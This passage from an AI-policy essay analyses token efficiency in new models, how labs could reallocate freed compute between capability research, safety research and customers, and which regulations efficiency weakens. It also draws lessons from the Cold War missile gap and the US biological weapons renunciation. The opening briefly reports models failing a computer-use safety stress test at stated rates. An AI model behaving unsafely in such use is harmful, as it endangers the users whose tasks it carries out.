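GPT-6.1 Sol is also somewhat less safe than Astra. Digital Trends reports that Sol failed 4.3% of the time in a stress test of computer use, compared with 2.4% for Astra. If those rates held in ordinary use, a customer who spent the savings on five times as many tasks would see about nine times as many failures. Sol's predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, failed 17.4% of the time, so customers who upgrade from it get a safer model at the same token price.

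### How many fewer tokens Opus 5.5 needs

Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as the company's first release since it called for pacing. Anthropic says the model does most work about as well as Claude Fable 5.1, and that typical jobs cost 40% less than on its predecessor, Opus 5.

The list prices of input and output tokens fell by only 20%, so the rest of the saving seems to come from using fewer tokens. Running cost is price times tokens, so if cost fell to 0.60 of its earlier level and price fell to 0.80, token use fell to 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75, a reduction of 25%.

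This assumes that every price fell by 20%. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*, the price of cache reads, which is what users pay when the model rereads stored text, fell by 60%. Let c be the share of an Opus 5 bill that went on cache reads. The same tokens at the new prices would cost 0.8 × (1 − c) + 0.4 × c, or 0.8 − 0.4c, of the old bill. A total saving of 40% then means that the number of tokens fell to

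0.6 / (0.8 − 0.4c)

of its old level, if all kinds of token fell in the same proportion.

| Share of the old bill spent on cache reads | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| 27% | 13% |
| 38% | 8% |
| 50% | None |

The two middle rows use measurements from *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), which recorded the tokens a coding agent used on software tasks. Cached input made up 90-94% of the tokens but only 27-38% of the spending at Kimi K3's prices, and its share of spending is the same at Opus 5's prices. Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance* reports that cache reads account for most of the cost of agentic and coding work. If they accounted for just half, the price cuts alone would explain the whole 40%. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 uses fewer tokens per task, so the true reduction in tokens is probably above zero, but its figures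 imply at most 25%.

Users can also change how many tokens a model uses by choosing how much effort it puts into a task. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) attributes most of the saving beyond the price cut to Anthropic's lowering of the default effort from high to medium. At medium effort, Opus 5.5 matched the best score of Opus 5 for a little over a fifth of the cost. At maximum effort, it used about 119,000 tokens per task, compared with 73,000 for Opus 5, and cost more to run.

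Single tasks vary even more. One early tester had both models audit and repair 200,000 lines of code, and Opus 5 used 2.5 times as many tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). The same model can therefore lower a customer's bill or use the saved tokens to produce better answers.

### What a lab could do with the chips it saves

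As an illustration, suppose a lab uses 45% of its compute to serve customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research, the shares Gan assumes in his models. If customers want the same work done and each task takes 25% fewer tokens, serving them takes 33.75% of the lab's compute, which frees 11.25 percentage points.

Moving the freed chips to capability research raises its share from 50% to 61.25%, a factor of 1.225. By Gan's square-root rule, the lab would work about 11% faster (√1.225 ≈ 1.11).

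Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, also gives formulas for safety research and for the date at which AI surpasses top human experts. They make it possible to compare three uses of the same chips:

| Where the freed compute goes | Result |
|---|---|
| Capability research | Research is 11% faster, and an 18-month period of dangerous progress ends about a month sooner |
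| Safety research | Safety knowledge grows 40% faster, with no delay to capabilities |
| Customers | They get a third more work done |

Safety research gains the most because it starts with so little compute. Gan considers a rule that moves about ten percentage points of compute from customers to safety research. The rule lowers his illustrative risk of catastrophe from 75% to 58%, but customers get worse service. A 25% saving in tokens would free the same amount of compute while customers got as much work done as before. A government that wanted more safety research could therefore claim the saved compute before a lab used it for something else.

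An 11% gain in research speed is probably too high. With the 8-13% reductions in the table above, the gain would be 4-6%. Anthropic's accounts also suggest that serving customers takes a smaller share of compute than Gan assumes. Serving paying customers took at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. At 27%, with nearly all the rest going to research, a 25% saving in tokens would speed up research by about 5%. Even if serving customers took no compute, a lab that divides its compute as Gan assumes would gain only 38%, because it would have no more chips to move from serving customers to research.

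The result also depends on the square-root assumption. When Gan replaces the exponent of 0.5 with values from 0.3 to 1, the original saving would make research between 6% and 22% faster.

Extra demand from customers may also use up the freed chips. According to Gan, research on the demand for tokens found short-run price elasticities just above one, meaning that a 1% lower price raises the quantity sold by slightly more than 1%. Suppose demand for finished work responds in the same way. If each task takes 25% fewer tokens and its price falls by 25%, customers will buy about a third more tasks. Total token use then stays about the same, and the lab frees no chips.

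Diario TI's *Anthropic reduce el costo de Claude Opus 5.5 para sesiones largas* reports Anthropic's data on use of its coding tool, Claude Code. Between March and September 2026, the text processed per request grew to 2.6 times its earlier level and the number of requests per instruction rose by more than 40%, so each instruction involved about 3.6 times as much text. Most of that was probably cheap rereading, and Anthropic did not disclose how many sessions it had studied. Still, a saving of 25% is small next to that growth.

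A lab can refuse to serve the extra demand. Anthropic says that demand for compute has historically exceeded its supply and that it prioritizes frontier research. Gan infers that Anthropic already sells less than customers would buy in order to keep chips for research. For such a lab, efficiency makes faster research possible, but how much faster depends on how its managers allocate its chips.

### Why estimates of falling prices disagree

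Researchers have tried to measure how fast a given level of capability gets cheaper. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, offers his own estimates and reviews earlier ones, including two by Epoch AI. The table expresses each as the number of times cheaper after a year:

| Source | What it follows | Times cheaper after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | The list price of the same model | 1.07 |
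| Zhu | The average list price of a given capability | 1.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The price of a given benchmark result | 5 to 10 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The part due to better algorithms | About 3 |
| Epoch AI | The cheapest model above a given score | 9 to 900 |
| Epoch AI | The cost of completing a given task | About 13 |

The first row is so low because labs seldom cut the price of a model already on sale and instead release a better one at a similar price. GPT-6.1 Sol has the same input and output prices as GPT-6 Sol, so an index that tracked each model separately would have shown almost no change, even though near-Astra capability had become five times cheaper. Zhu therefore relates prices to each model's estimated capability, and finds that prices fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026.

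His 40% is an average over models of all qualities, including expensive ones that few people would choose. Epoch AI's higher figures follow only the cheapest model that reaches a given score, and they depend on which score is used. If only one expensive model has just reached a score, that level of performance can become many times cheaper when a second company reaches it. If dozens of models have long exceeded the score, the price has less room to fall.

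Zhu found that two months, February and September 2025, accounted for half of the total price decline, as new models such as DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini entered the market. His index did not fall from January to July 2026. If new models bring most of the price cuts, a slowdown that delayed releases would also delay cheaper AI.

The measure of capability is doubtful because scores on six of the benchmarks Zhu relies on most look as if the questions had leaked into newer models' training data. Leaving out these benchmarks barely changes the ranking of models, but it removes more than half of the price decline under two of his three statistical treatments. His data don't establish a decline in the price of a completed task, but they are a weak test because he had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months.

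In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) try to separate efficiency from other reasons for lower prices. They look only at open models, whose prices depend less on how hard labs compete, and divide out the fall in hardware prices. This leaves a gain of about three times a year from better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the gain at 3.2 times a year on one test of difficult science questions, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

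The threefold figure is the most relevant to how much a lab can do with its chips, because a price cut that comes out of profit saves no compute. For customers and small developers who rent a model, the full fall in price matters, whatever caused it.

Total spending can still rise. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the latest frontier models grew three- to 18-fold a year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer. Labs were using efficiency gains to run more capable models. If a rule stopped them from building more capable models, they could use more of each gain to lower prices or increase volume.

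### A small stock of chips and a large one

Efficiency gains help a follower reach capabilities the leader already had. Suppose the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* suggests when it finds similar rates for training and use. A country with a ninth of the leader's compute could then match the results of the leader's present training runs after two years without more chips, because 3 × 3 = 9. Buying chips would get it there sooner.

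Running the models gets cheaper too. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) compares the best model with the best one that a user on a fixed budget can run. In the paper's mathematical model, a user whose costs fall tenfold can run an AI model ten times larger. The leading developer can slow this process by keeping its methods secret, but if it has stopped advancing, the models such users can afford will eventually catch up.

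However, the leader can use most of the same methods, so the ratio between the two countries stays at nine. Some methods also favour the side with more compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues, which accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. A follower that trains smaller models would gain less from these changes, which is a reason to think that two years is too short.

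A halt upsets this balance, because a leader that trains no new models has no use for cheaper training. It can still use cheaper tokens to serve more customers, run more defensive agents or do more safety research with the chips it has. The follower can use cheaper training to catch up and cheaper tokens to serve its customers. So efficiency leaves the race roughly even while both sides are training new models, but helps the follower catch up sooner once the leader has stopped. Pacing avoids part of this problem, because the leader keeps training models and also benefits from cheaper training.

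Companies can also use efficiency as a selling point. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) describes labs as competing more and more on the useful work they deliver per dollar. Opus 5.5 roughly matches Fable 5.1 and costs 60% less per token, which shows that a lab that has called for pacing can still give customers a reason to stay. But Opus 5.5 also took first place on the Artificial Analysis index, so its success doesn't show that customers would have been content with efficiency alone.

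On the trend in Morningstar's figures, the market price of a given level of performance falls by roughly 62% in six months. A lab that froze its capabilities but improved its algorithms at the threefold rate would cut its own costs by 42% in that time. Cheaper hardware would cover part of the remaining gap, and the rest would come out of its profit. The lab would still lose much less profit during a six-month slowdown than if it sold an unchanged model at an unchanged cost. The same efficiency gain could be worth more to a Chinese lab that cannot buy enough chips to meet demand, because it would let the lab serve customers it now turns away.

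### Which rules efficiency weakens

Better algorithms weaken a limit on training compute more than they weaken other limits. If a regulator froze the largest permitted training run and algorithms improved threefold each year, then after one year a lab could train a model within the limit that would previously have needed three times as much compute. The Institute for Progress equates each doubling of compute with 3.25 months of progress. At that rate, the frontier would still advance by about five months each year, more than two fifths of its old speed. To keep capability constant, the regulator would have to lower the limit by two thirds every year.

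The leak might be far smaller if efficiency depends on scale. The 2.6-fold gain that was independent of scale equals about 9% a year, worth less than half a month of progress. That is probably too low, since a new method can work well at today's scale even if nobody trains anything larger. The two figures still differ too much for anyone to set a schedule for tightening the limit with much confidence. The capability-based thresholds Amodei prefers avoid this difficulty if the tests are good.

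A limit on training also doesn't cover the computing used when people run a model. Opus 5.5 reached its top score partly by using 119,000 tokens per task at maximum effort, up from 73,000. As tokens get cheaper, more users can afford to run a model at its highest setting.

A limit on the share of compute that goes to research holds up better against gains in token efficiency. A lab that had to keep research at 50% of its compute could not shift the 11 points it saved on serving customers to research, so the speed gain in the worked example would disappear. But AI agents now do part of the research, and they also need fewer tokens. If agents used all of the lab's research compute and needed 25% fewer tokens for the same work, they would do a third more work within the same share. On the square-root assumption, research would speed up by 15%, and the regulator would have to lower the limit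 from 50% to 37.5% to cancel the gain. Agents use only part of the research compute today, so the effect is smaller, but it will grow as automation advances.

Inspectors would also have to know which tokens served research. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell training from the ordinary running of a model, but this wouldn't identify all research, because an agent that designs experiments is also a model running. Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool, and its estimate that about 6% of research compute went to safety relies on labels that staff assigned as best they could for one week. AI Futures Project has proposed reserving a minimum share of compute for customers, which would be easier to check from bills. Under that rule, efficiency gains would let customers get more work done instead of giving researchers more chips.

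Limits on release still restrict access to capabilities that only the withheld model has, but they do little about cheaper versions of what the public already has. If a regulator defines the limit by a level of dangerous capability, it should test each model at maximum effort, with as many attempts as an attacker could afford, and repeat the test when prices fall. A model that passes when a thousand attempts cost $20,000 might fail when they cost $4,000.

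Cheap models close to the frontier also help trailing labs learn through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A lab can buy about five answers from Sol for the price of one from GPT-6 Astra, so safeguards against copying matter more than before. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra kept its answers from Chinese labs, but releasing Sol made answers almost as good as GPT-6 Astra's much cheaper to collect.

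A lab can also use a model it never releases to train a cheaper one for sale, which is ordinary distillation within one company. Outsiders do not know whether OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Sol. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would restrict the use of a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models. Unless the law also covered small models trained on that model's answers, a lab could use that time to bring most of the new capability to market at a fraction of the price.

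## The missile gap and the end of the US biological weapons programme

Nobody can yet observe how China would respond to a slower American AI industry. But declassified government estimates and former insiders' accounts now make it possible to check what Americans feared or hoped about a rival in two Cold War episodes. From 1957 to 1961, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles. In November 1969, the United States gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same.

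### From five hundred missiles to four

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Weeks later it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies then had to forecast how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would deploy. The first three figures below come from the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), a declassified file that contains an internal review, and the last comes from Day's *Of myths and missiles*.

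| Date | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| Estimate of December 1957 | Could reach 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| Estimate of February 1960 | Probably 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961 |
| Estimate of September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in operation |
| Historians' later count | 4 missiles |

The February 1960 forecast was therefore at least 35 times too high. The Army and Navy expected about 140 launchers, while the Air Force, the State Department and the Joint Staff expected closer to 200, according to the State Department's published text of the *National Intelligence Estimate*.

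American intelligence analysts had good evidence about Soviet missile tests but very little about deployment. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in February 1961 that his analysts could judge the missile's range and design with reasonable confidence because they monitored the test range. He would have preferred not to estimate the number of missiles, but military planners needed a figure because the weapon was so dangerous. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country. The analysts decided that a lack of firm evidence of launchers did not mean there were none, and Air Force generals argued that there could be large numbers in the areas that had not been photographed.

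So the analysts estimated what the Soviet Union was able to build and assumed that it would want to build that much. They later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model. British intelligence had much the same raw evidence but estimated ICBMs more accurately, which suggests that the American error was partly due to the analysts' assumptions.

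Better evidence, including photographs from the first spy satellites, ended the dispute in 1961. The *National Intelligence Estimate* of 21 September 1961, also published by the State Department, describes itself as standing "on firmer ground than any previous estimate".

### Who wanted the gap to be real

The United States was never behind. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* notes that the first American ICBM entered service in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one, and that the Soviet Union had deployed only two by the end of 1960. The public comparison had been between the number of missiles the Soviet Union could build and the number the United States planned to build. In January 1960 the Defense Department switched to estimating how many the Soviet Union would probably build, but that estimate was still far off.

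Democrats used the gap against President Eisenhower's Republican administration. In October 1960, John F. Kennedy, the Democratic candidate for president, said on television that the Soviet Union would be ahead in "those very decisive weapons of war in the early 1960s". Day shows that the director of the CIA had briefed Kennedy on Soviet missiles in July, contrary to the common story that he had no access to the secret intelligence. But Kennedy could not have learned from the briefing that the gap was imaginary, because the forecast of 140 to 200 launchers still stood on election day.

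The Air Force, which would operate the American missiles, benefited from high estimates of the Soviet force and consistently produced the highest. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also encouraged the overestimates by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than Americans' belief in Soviet power. A rival's claims about its own progress are therefore poor evidence, especially when people on both sides benefit from them.

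### How much the United States bought because of it

The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* describes both the Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations as struggling to make policy in response to the supposed Soviet advantage. The false estimate may have helped to keep American spending high, but it did not start the build-up. The first American ICBM entered service less than two years after Sputnik, so its development must have begun before the launch. Spending on strategic forces was also high before the missile gap began. According to the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974), it stayed on a high plateau from 1956 to 1961 and fell afterwards.

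The size of the final missile force had other causes. The military writer John D. Gresham reports that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, wanted to match the Soviet force, while the Air Force's Strategic Air Command pressed for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times as many as the United States eventually built. Even a thousand was far more than the Soviet Union had in September 1961. The first Minuteman entered service in 1962, and by then officials who read the estimates knew that the gap did not exist. A *National Intelligence Estimate* of March 1963, published by the State Department, found no evidence that the Soviet Union was trying even to match American numbers. A belief that the United States was behind therefore cannot explain why it kept building. Military pressure, programmes already under way and fear of later Soviet growth are more likely reasons.

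That fear turned out to be reasonable. Wohlstetter argues that American intelligence underestimated future Soviet deployments for far longer than the three years or so of the missile gap. By 1969 the Soviet force was catching up with the American one. Analysts could use satellites to count the missiles already in place, but not to find out how many the Soviet Union would decide to build. Similarly, measuring how far a rival lags in AI does not show how long it would take to catch up, because that also depends on its future decisions.

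### Why Nixon could give up biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969. His order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), separated chemical from biological warfare and renamed the biological side a "research program". From 1970 to 1972 the United States destroyed its biological agents and munitions in front of American and foreign journalists.

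The official reason for ending the programme was that the weapons lacked military usefulness. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* disputes this, because secret American field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a massive scale. It suggests that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb" in the hands of hostile developing countries, and that Nixon wanted to mislead those countries into thinking such weapons were not worth the effort. He also faced strong criticism at home and abroad for the use of toxic herbicides in Vietnam.

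These explanations fit together. Biological weapons add little to the power of a country with thousands of nuclear warheads, but they would give a poor country its first way to destroy a city. The United States was therefore better off if nobody had them, and it could give up its own first because it could still answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention followed, and the Soviet Union signed it in April 1972 while already violating its terms. The treaty had weak provisions for verifying compliance, investigating suspected violations and punishing violators. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that these weaknesses became widely understood only when the Soviet programme came to light two decades later.

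### The Soviet programme that grew in secret

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since about 1928, but by the late 1960s the programme was making little progress. The state had suppressed genetics for decades in favour of the theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, and many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological ones unnecessary. According to one of the programme's scientists, military commanders considered closing it.

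Instead, sometime between 1969 and 1971, the government secretly decided to expand it and to use genetic engineering to make deadlier germs. The documents remain classified, so Zilinskas reconstructs the decision largely from interviews with former scientists. He attributes it mainly to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, wanted Soviet biology to catch up with the West and knew that the military had money. He reportedly said that nobody in the party's Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, but one weapon would get full support. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, wanted to save it.

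The new programme became the largest in the world. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants, many of them under civilian cover. Its scientists prepared smallpox, plague and Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, for use as weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) judged that its capabilities far exceeded those of any other known programme. Western governments learned its full scale only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

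The Soviet Union sped up its programme after the American renunciation and broke a treaty. But the renunciation was probably not the main cause. A secret Soviet decree of August 1967, two years before Nixon's announcement, had already called for preparations to match what Moscow saw as a large and successful American programme. Ovchinnikov also wanted to catch up with Western genetics regardless of Nixon's decision. Zilinskas thinks that the decision may even have helped the Soviet officers who saw no need for biological weapons. But he also thinks the Soviet Union was motivated partly by the hope of surprising opponents who had given up such weapons.

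Many people who built the Soviet programme did not believe the American one had ended. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists at compulsory briefings that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained the visit was superficial. Zilinskas believes the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the truth but may not have passed it on. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped the armed forces get money for new weapons.

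Bangor Daily News' *book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports a finding by Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg that the Soviet Union appears to have increased its production of anthrax weapons because it wrongly believed that the United States, which had ended its programme, was still making them. The mistake was similar to the American belief in a missile gap.

### Was the renunciation futile?

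As a way to stop the Soviet programme, it failed. Whether it left the United States worse off is a different question.

The United States lost the ability to respond to a biological attack in kind. It also spent about two decades facing weapons it did not know about and could not have defended against. Former Soviet scientists guessed that the Soviet military might have used contagious diseases to kill the survivors of a nuclear war, or other germs to sicken the defenders of ports and airfields in a smaller war. But an American stockpile of biological weapons could have helped only by deterring an attack, which nuclear weapons already did. Vaccines, drugs and detectors would have protected people from diseases such as smallpox, and Nixon's decision left the United States free to develop them.

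The Soviet Union got little from its large lead while the programme lasted, though the lead might have mattered a great deal in a war. Zilinskas notes that a secret arsenal has no deterrent value. Moscow could not threaten anyone with weapons it denied having, so its lead won it no known concession.

The gains are harder to measure. The United States no longer risked an accident at its own weapons plants like the one in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet plant and drifted over parts of the city of Sverdlovsk and six villages. The convention also gave other countries a rule to enforce. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken it, and Russia promised to open its facilities to American and British inspectors. Russia did not keep the promise, and under Vladimir Putin it again denied that the Soviet programme had existed. Nobody knows how many poorer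 countries decided against biological weapons because the United States had declared them useless.

The United States lost little by renouncing biological weapons, partly because it kept its nuclear arsenal. It might have lost more if war had come.

### How far each case resembles AI

| | Missile gap | Biological weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could others observe the rival's progress? | Tests, yes; launchers, reliably only from 1961 | Very little before 1989 | Released models, yes; unreleased models and research, no |
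| Did the follower learn from the leader? | Not for its first ICBM | Yes, mostly from open research | Yes, from research and from the models themselves |
| Was commercial revenue at stake? | No, but military budgets were | No | Yes |
| Did governments think the technology decisive? | Yes | Not in Washington; perhaps in Moscow | Many officials do |

China's AI industry is easier to observe than the Soviet weapons laboratories were, because its companies publish many of their models and methods. But Western governments failed for years to grasp the scale of the Soviet programme, which was spread over more than 50 sites, so there is reason to doubt that they would notice a secret state AI project from a distance. Satellites ended the missile gap, but an equivalent for AI is unlikely, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever it is computing.

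The biological case makes restraint look more futile than it would be in AI. Nixon closed the weapons laboratories but left civilian biology alone, and the Soviet programme depended on new genetic engineering techniques that Western scientists were publishing in ordinary journals. The American halt therefore deprived the Soviet programme of almost nothing. In AI, a US slowdown would also delay China to some extent, because Chinese developers learn from American advances. A rule that restricted only military uses of AI would be closer to what Nixon did, because rivals could still learn from civilian models.

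AI is harder to restrain than biological weapons were because companies make money from it. The United States did not sell its anthrax, and no company's share price depended on it. A president who ordered AI companies to slow down would put their sales and share prices at risk. The missile gap is a better guide because the Air Force stood to gain funding from the fear of falling behind, much as AI companies now have sales to protect.

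The main difference between the two cases is whether the technology was decisive. Nixon could accept being second in biological weapons because the United States still had nuclear weapons, which mattered more. His example offers no reassurance to people who expect AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage. It is a useful precedent for those who doubt that AI can overcome nuclear deterrence, because the United States fell far behind in biological weapons and remained secure. The case cannot show which view is right, so it gives only conditional support to the claim that being overtaken is tolerable.

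In the missile case, American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union's best chance to gain a decisive advantage would come in mid-1961, when American bomber and missile bases would still be vulnerable. It expected the danger to pass soon, once the United States had built protected sites, so the Soviet lead would have been temporary even if the forecast had been correct. An AI lead might close in the same way, but it could also grow if better models help to build their successors, which missiles cannot do.

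The missile gap also differs from the present race in what people got wrong. Kennedy claimed that the Soviet Union would soon be ahead when the United States was already ahead. Today most of those who warn about China accept that American models are better and argue about what would happen if the United States slowed down, a prediction that no satellite photograph could disprove. The consequences of overestimating a rival are different too. The United States could afford missiles it did not need, but AI developers who move too fast because of this mistake may cause the accident that a slowdown was meant to prevent.

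## Whether talk of a race makes developers go faster

Most of the American missile build-up had causes other than the imaginary missile gap, so fear of falling behind does not always make a country go much faster. In AI, the race narrative, which describes development as a contest that one country must win, could persuade a government to drop safety rules or spend more on AI. That would speed up development only if the rules or the money affect how fast labs work. Fear of a rival could also make developers hurry without any change in policy.

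Premise 1 of the futility argument assumes that the rival's speed is fixed. If talk of a race speeds up both sides, the premise is partly true because people keep repeating it, and a government could slow its rival a little by changing its own rhetoric.

### From a reporting rule to "Winning the Race"

President Biden's 2023 executive order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government before releasing a model above a certain level of capability. Trump repealed it on his first day back in office in January 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). A few days later he told officials to change policies that might hold back AI. In July the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which says that the country is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Its measures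 include removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially the Defense Department.

DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump repealed Biden's order. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 proved Trump right, because Biden had held back American companies without asking whether China would do the same. But R1 can hardly have caused a repeal announced the same day, so Sacks was using a rival's success to defend a policy the administration had already chosen.

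The race argument has also failed to get a law passed. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but Congress did not enact it. In December Trump instead issued an order on overriding state AI laws (Lathrop GPM, *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*, 2026).

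People who agree that there is a race have also drawn opposite conclusions about policy. Biden's officials decided to keep advanced chips away from China. Sacks argued that the United States wins if the world runs on American technology, and that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own. Anthropic cites the race to argue for tighter export controls, while Nvidia cites it to argue against them. In debates about rules for American labs, though, people have mostly used the race to argue for fewer rules.

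Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered the armed forces to build AI into many of their systems, said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes him as an example of race thinking. He was openly trading safety for speed, but in using AI rather than developing it.

### How a 90-day review became a 30-day one

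In May 2026 the race argument delayed and weakened an order that officials had drafted after Anthropic's Mythos model proved very good at finding weaknesses in software. Under the draft, companies could choose to submit their most advanced models to government agencies up to 90 days before release. The draft expressly ruled out a mandatory licence, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

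On 21 May, Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI about three hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had phoned the president that morning. He reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American companies and give China the lead. Kahn (2026) adds in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. Both run companies that develop advanced models and would have faced pressure to submit them for review. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported the review.

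China may not have been the president's main reason. One source quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein said that Trump "just hates regulation". But more than 60 of his political allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had just asked him to make testing compulsory. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, 79% wanted the government to test models before release.

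Trump signed the order twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. The text was nearly identical to the leaked draft, according to Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, describes two notable changes. The order gave the Commerce Secretary a role, and it cut the government's early access to models from up to 90 days to up to 30. Some people in the industry had asked for 14. According to BGR, the 30 days end when a developer gives the model to other trusted partners, but according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, they end when the model is released.

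Even if the race argument was entirely responsible for the change, it saved at most 60 days per model, and only for companies that chose to take part. A shorter review also lets companies release a finished model sooner, but it doesn't speed up development of the next one. Anthropic had voluntarily held back Mythos for about four months, longer than the original draft proposed.

### How much speed the policies added

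The earlier repeal probably saved American labs very little time, because Biden's order required them to report test results but not to wait for approval. A 90-day review would have delayed them more. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft order, accept that a lab taking part would ship later than one that did not. They also cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. If government testers could not keep up with that pace, models might have had to queue for review.

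Public spending on AI has been too small to determine how fast developers go. The Defense Department's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while defence contractors warned about China. The 2024 figure is less than 0.3% of the $650 billion that four American technology companies planned to spend in 2026. Faster permits for data centres and power plants could matter more, because labs are short of computing power. If the government shortened the construction of a large data centre by a year, a lab could start bigger training runs a year earlier.

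Talk of a race may have affected the pace of AI development most in China, by slowing it. Washington justified its chip controls as necessary to stay ahead, and Moonshot expects longer gaps between its major releases if it also loses its foreign data centres. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay by the consultant Paul Triolo, argues that the controls will also have the opposite effect over time. They cost Western chip companies revenue that pays for research, and Huawei responded by trying to rebuild the whole semiconductor supply chain inside China. If Huawei succeeds, the controls will have led to the removal of one of the main limits on the speed of Chinese AI development.

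Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, doubts that deregulation speeds up innovation at all. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the policy of giving up safety oversight to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". It makes sense, he argues, only if the following three claims are true:

- A burst of speed produces a lasting lead.
- Safety rules slow innovation substantially.
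- Getting ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure.

Abiri rejects all three. Against a lasting lead, he cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. A gap of a few percent can still mean a lag of several months, but this one narrowed quickly. On security, he argues that weaker rules make it easier for attackers to use AI for disinformation or biological weapons, and that racing leads countries to deploy systems they cannot control.

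To assess how rules affect competitiveness, Abiri relies largely on environmental regulation, citing a review that found its effects to be generally small. The same may be true of rules about testing, reporting and liability, which companies can follow while they keep developing. It cannot be true of rules meant to slow frontier development, such as a limit on research compute, because they work only if they slow labs down. Abiri's argument therefore supports ordinary safety rules much better than it supports a slowdown.

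### Is "race" the wrong word?

Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, think the race metaphor does harm. The space race ended when one side reached the Moon, but military AI has no such endpoint. A country that gained a temporary lead could make it permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or credibly threatening annihilation. They think politicians who talk of winning should say whether they mean one of these.

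They also argue that when a leader speeds up, its followers do too. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it worked. The release still showed competitors that the approach was worth the effort, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Gan's two-country model relies on the same mechanism, since its follower learns faster when the leader is further ahead.

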